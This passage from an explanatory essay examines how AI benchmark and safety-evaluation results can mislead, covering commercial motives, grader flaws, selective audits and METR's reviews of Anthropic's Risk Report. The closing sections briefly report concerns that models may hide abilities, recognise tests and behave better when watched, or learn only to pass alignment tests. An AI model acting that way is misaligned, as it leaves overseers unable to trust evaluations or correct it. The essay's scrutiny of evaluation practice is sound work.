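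Companies usually test agents on their own computers, so no outside site has a record of the results they didn't publish. The Arena case makes it more plausible that companies also publish agentic scores selectively, but it can't show how often they do.

### What the critics have to gain

Many critics of benchmarks also sell something. Datacurve published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro to launch a competing benchmark. Heiner works for Surge, which pays experts to create and judge material for AI evaluation. Heiner used the same talk to promote Surge's writing benchmark.

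Heiner's criticisms may still be right. For example, Heiner says the grader for one AutomationBench task accepts only one phone number format, although the instructions don't specify one. Claude Fable reportedly did the task correctly 80% of the time but scored 20%, the same as the weaker Claude Haiku. Anyone with access to the task can check whether the grader works like this, whatever Heiner's motives.

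Heiner also says that Surge found Claude Opus could complete SWE-bench Verified tasks from memory, and that Anthropic reported a score for Opus 4.8 without disclosing this. Surge compared the model's recall of the tasks with its recall of other material from the same projects, which is sensible because any coding model will know some public code. But without the results, outsiders can't judge how much of the score came from memory.

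*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) examines a conflict of interest at companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank their models. Scale AI, for instance, has listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while evaluating their models. Such a company could design tests that suit its customers. Even if it doesn't, its experts may prefer models trained on the experts' own writing.

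To simulate this, Bansal and Maini trained two copies of a Mistral model, one on answers written by GPT-4o and the other on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on about 800 prompts. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that copy 39.1% of the time. The result depended on the judge, but the experiment can't show which judge was more biased, because nobody established which copy was better. The experiment also used models as judges in place of human experts, and Bansal and Maini say they don't see this effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. Maini also has a commercial interest through the data company DatologyAI.

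OpenAI disowned SWE-Bench Pro the day before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. METR dates its own evaluation of the finished model to June 26, so OpenAI had time to find out how Sol did on Pro before publishing its audit of the benchmark. Scale AI's revision largely confirmed the audit, but a company that audits only the tests it does badly on could mislead readers about which benchmarks are worst, even if all its findings are accurate. OpenAI's earlier audit of Verified, a benchmark it had helped create, is some evidence that it doesn't choose its audits this way.

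### Reasons to get it right

Companies need accurate measurements for their own decisions. OpenAI uses evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to deploy, and warns that flawed ones can lead researchers to work on the wrong things. A developer that trains its agents to satisfy broken tests could spend a lot of money making the agents worse.

This doesn't necessarily make public scores more reliable, because a company can use accurate private tests for its own decisions and advertise its results on other tests. A company may also not know how much to doubt a benchmark. Heiner points out that a developer can't easily tell which unsolved tasks are broken and which are just hard until its models have solved all the fair ones.

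Customers with technical staff can test a model on their own work before paying for it, so an inflated score may persuade them to try it but not to buy it. Ordinary users take longer to notice, but they do complain. Heiner describes a common pattern in which a company announces impressive scores, people find the model disappointing, and they accuse the company of "benchmaxxing", or training for benchmarks at the expense of what users want. Reiter doubts that criticism harms companies much, and neither Heiner nor Reiter measures the damage to a company's reputation.

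The law also sets some limits on what companies can claim. In the United States, advertisers must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, although this rule usually doesn't cover vague boasts. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that the underlying model worked well only on academic writing, and that the detector was right 53% of the time on general text. A company takes a similar risk if it presents a narrow benchmark score as proof of a much broader ability.

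Buyers have also sued over benchmarks. In 2014, Intel agreed to pay $15 each to some buyers of Pentium 4 computers to settle a lawsuit accusing it of manipulating benchmark results. Intel denied wrongdoing. US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts, including through true statements that leave out something essential. An investor suing for fraud would have to show that the omission mattered and that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. That would be difficult if the company had described its test conditions in a footnote.

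Regulators also use benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues note that benchmarks help determine whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. A high score may therefore bring a company extra obligations instead of customers.

### When a low score is convenient

AI companies test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. If a model does badly, the company can release it with fewer safeguards. The company therefore benefits from errors that lower the model's score, though the same errors would hurt it in the table of benchmark results it publishes at launch. If a model can do 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, but a poor harness makes it fail half of those, it will score 30%.

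A critic who tracks AI companies' safety practices argued in 2025 that their reports mostly didn't support their claims about dangerous abilities. The main complaint was that companies published results without explaining why those results showed that a model was safe:

- **OpenAI** reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its model o3. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but not what result would show that they had reached that point.
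- **Google DeepMind** gave results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, without comparing them to human performance.
- **Anthropic** said that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain what those thresholds meant.

The critic also argued that companies underestimated their models by testing them badly. In the most extreme example, Meta used cybersecurity tests to argue that a model lacked dangerous abilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with a better setup, the success rate on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's low scores were no evidence that the model was safe, though the critic didn't think it was dangerous.

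Two other examples involved AI research tasks. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for an older Claude model on part of RE-Bench, where METR had already got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then about 0.72 after it counted several attempts instead of one. Counting several attempts can make a model look more reliable than it is in a launch table, but it is often the right choice in a safety test because someone trying to cause harm can keep trying.

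The critic chose these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how often companies test badly. They also come from 2025 or earlier. Companies do sometimes reach inconvenient conclusions. In 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in the family as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology, which means stronger safeguards, although it says none reaches its threshold for AI self-improvement.

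### Letting outsiders check

At Anthropic's request, METR reviewed the safety case in the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

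The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions in response to its feedback.

Anthropic had acknowledged some of the same problems. The limitations listed in its report include that its models might have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that knows it is being tested could behave better than usual. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, because some information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

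METR had greater access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Outside reviews can also lead a company to change its report. After reviewing the same section of Anthropic's February report, METR said it expected Anthropic to update the public version.

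Evaluators who get more access can't always publish the evidence they find. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. OpenAI's communications and legal teams likewise had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

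Both companies may have good reasons for secrecy, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgment. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make safety claims specific enough to verify. They do report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to pass those tests.
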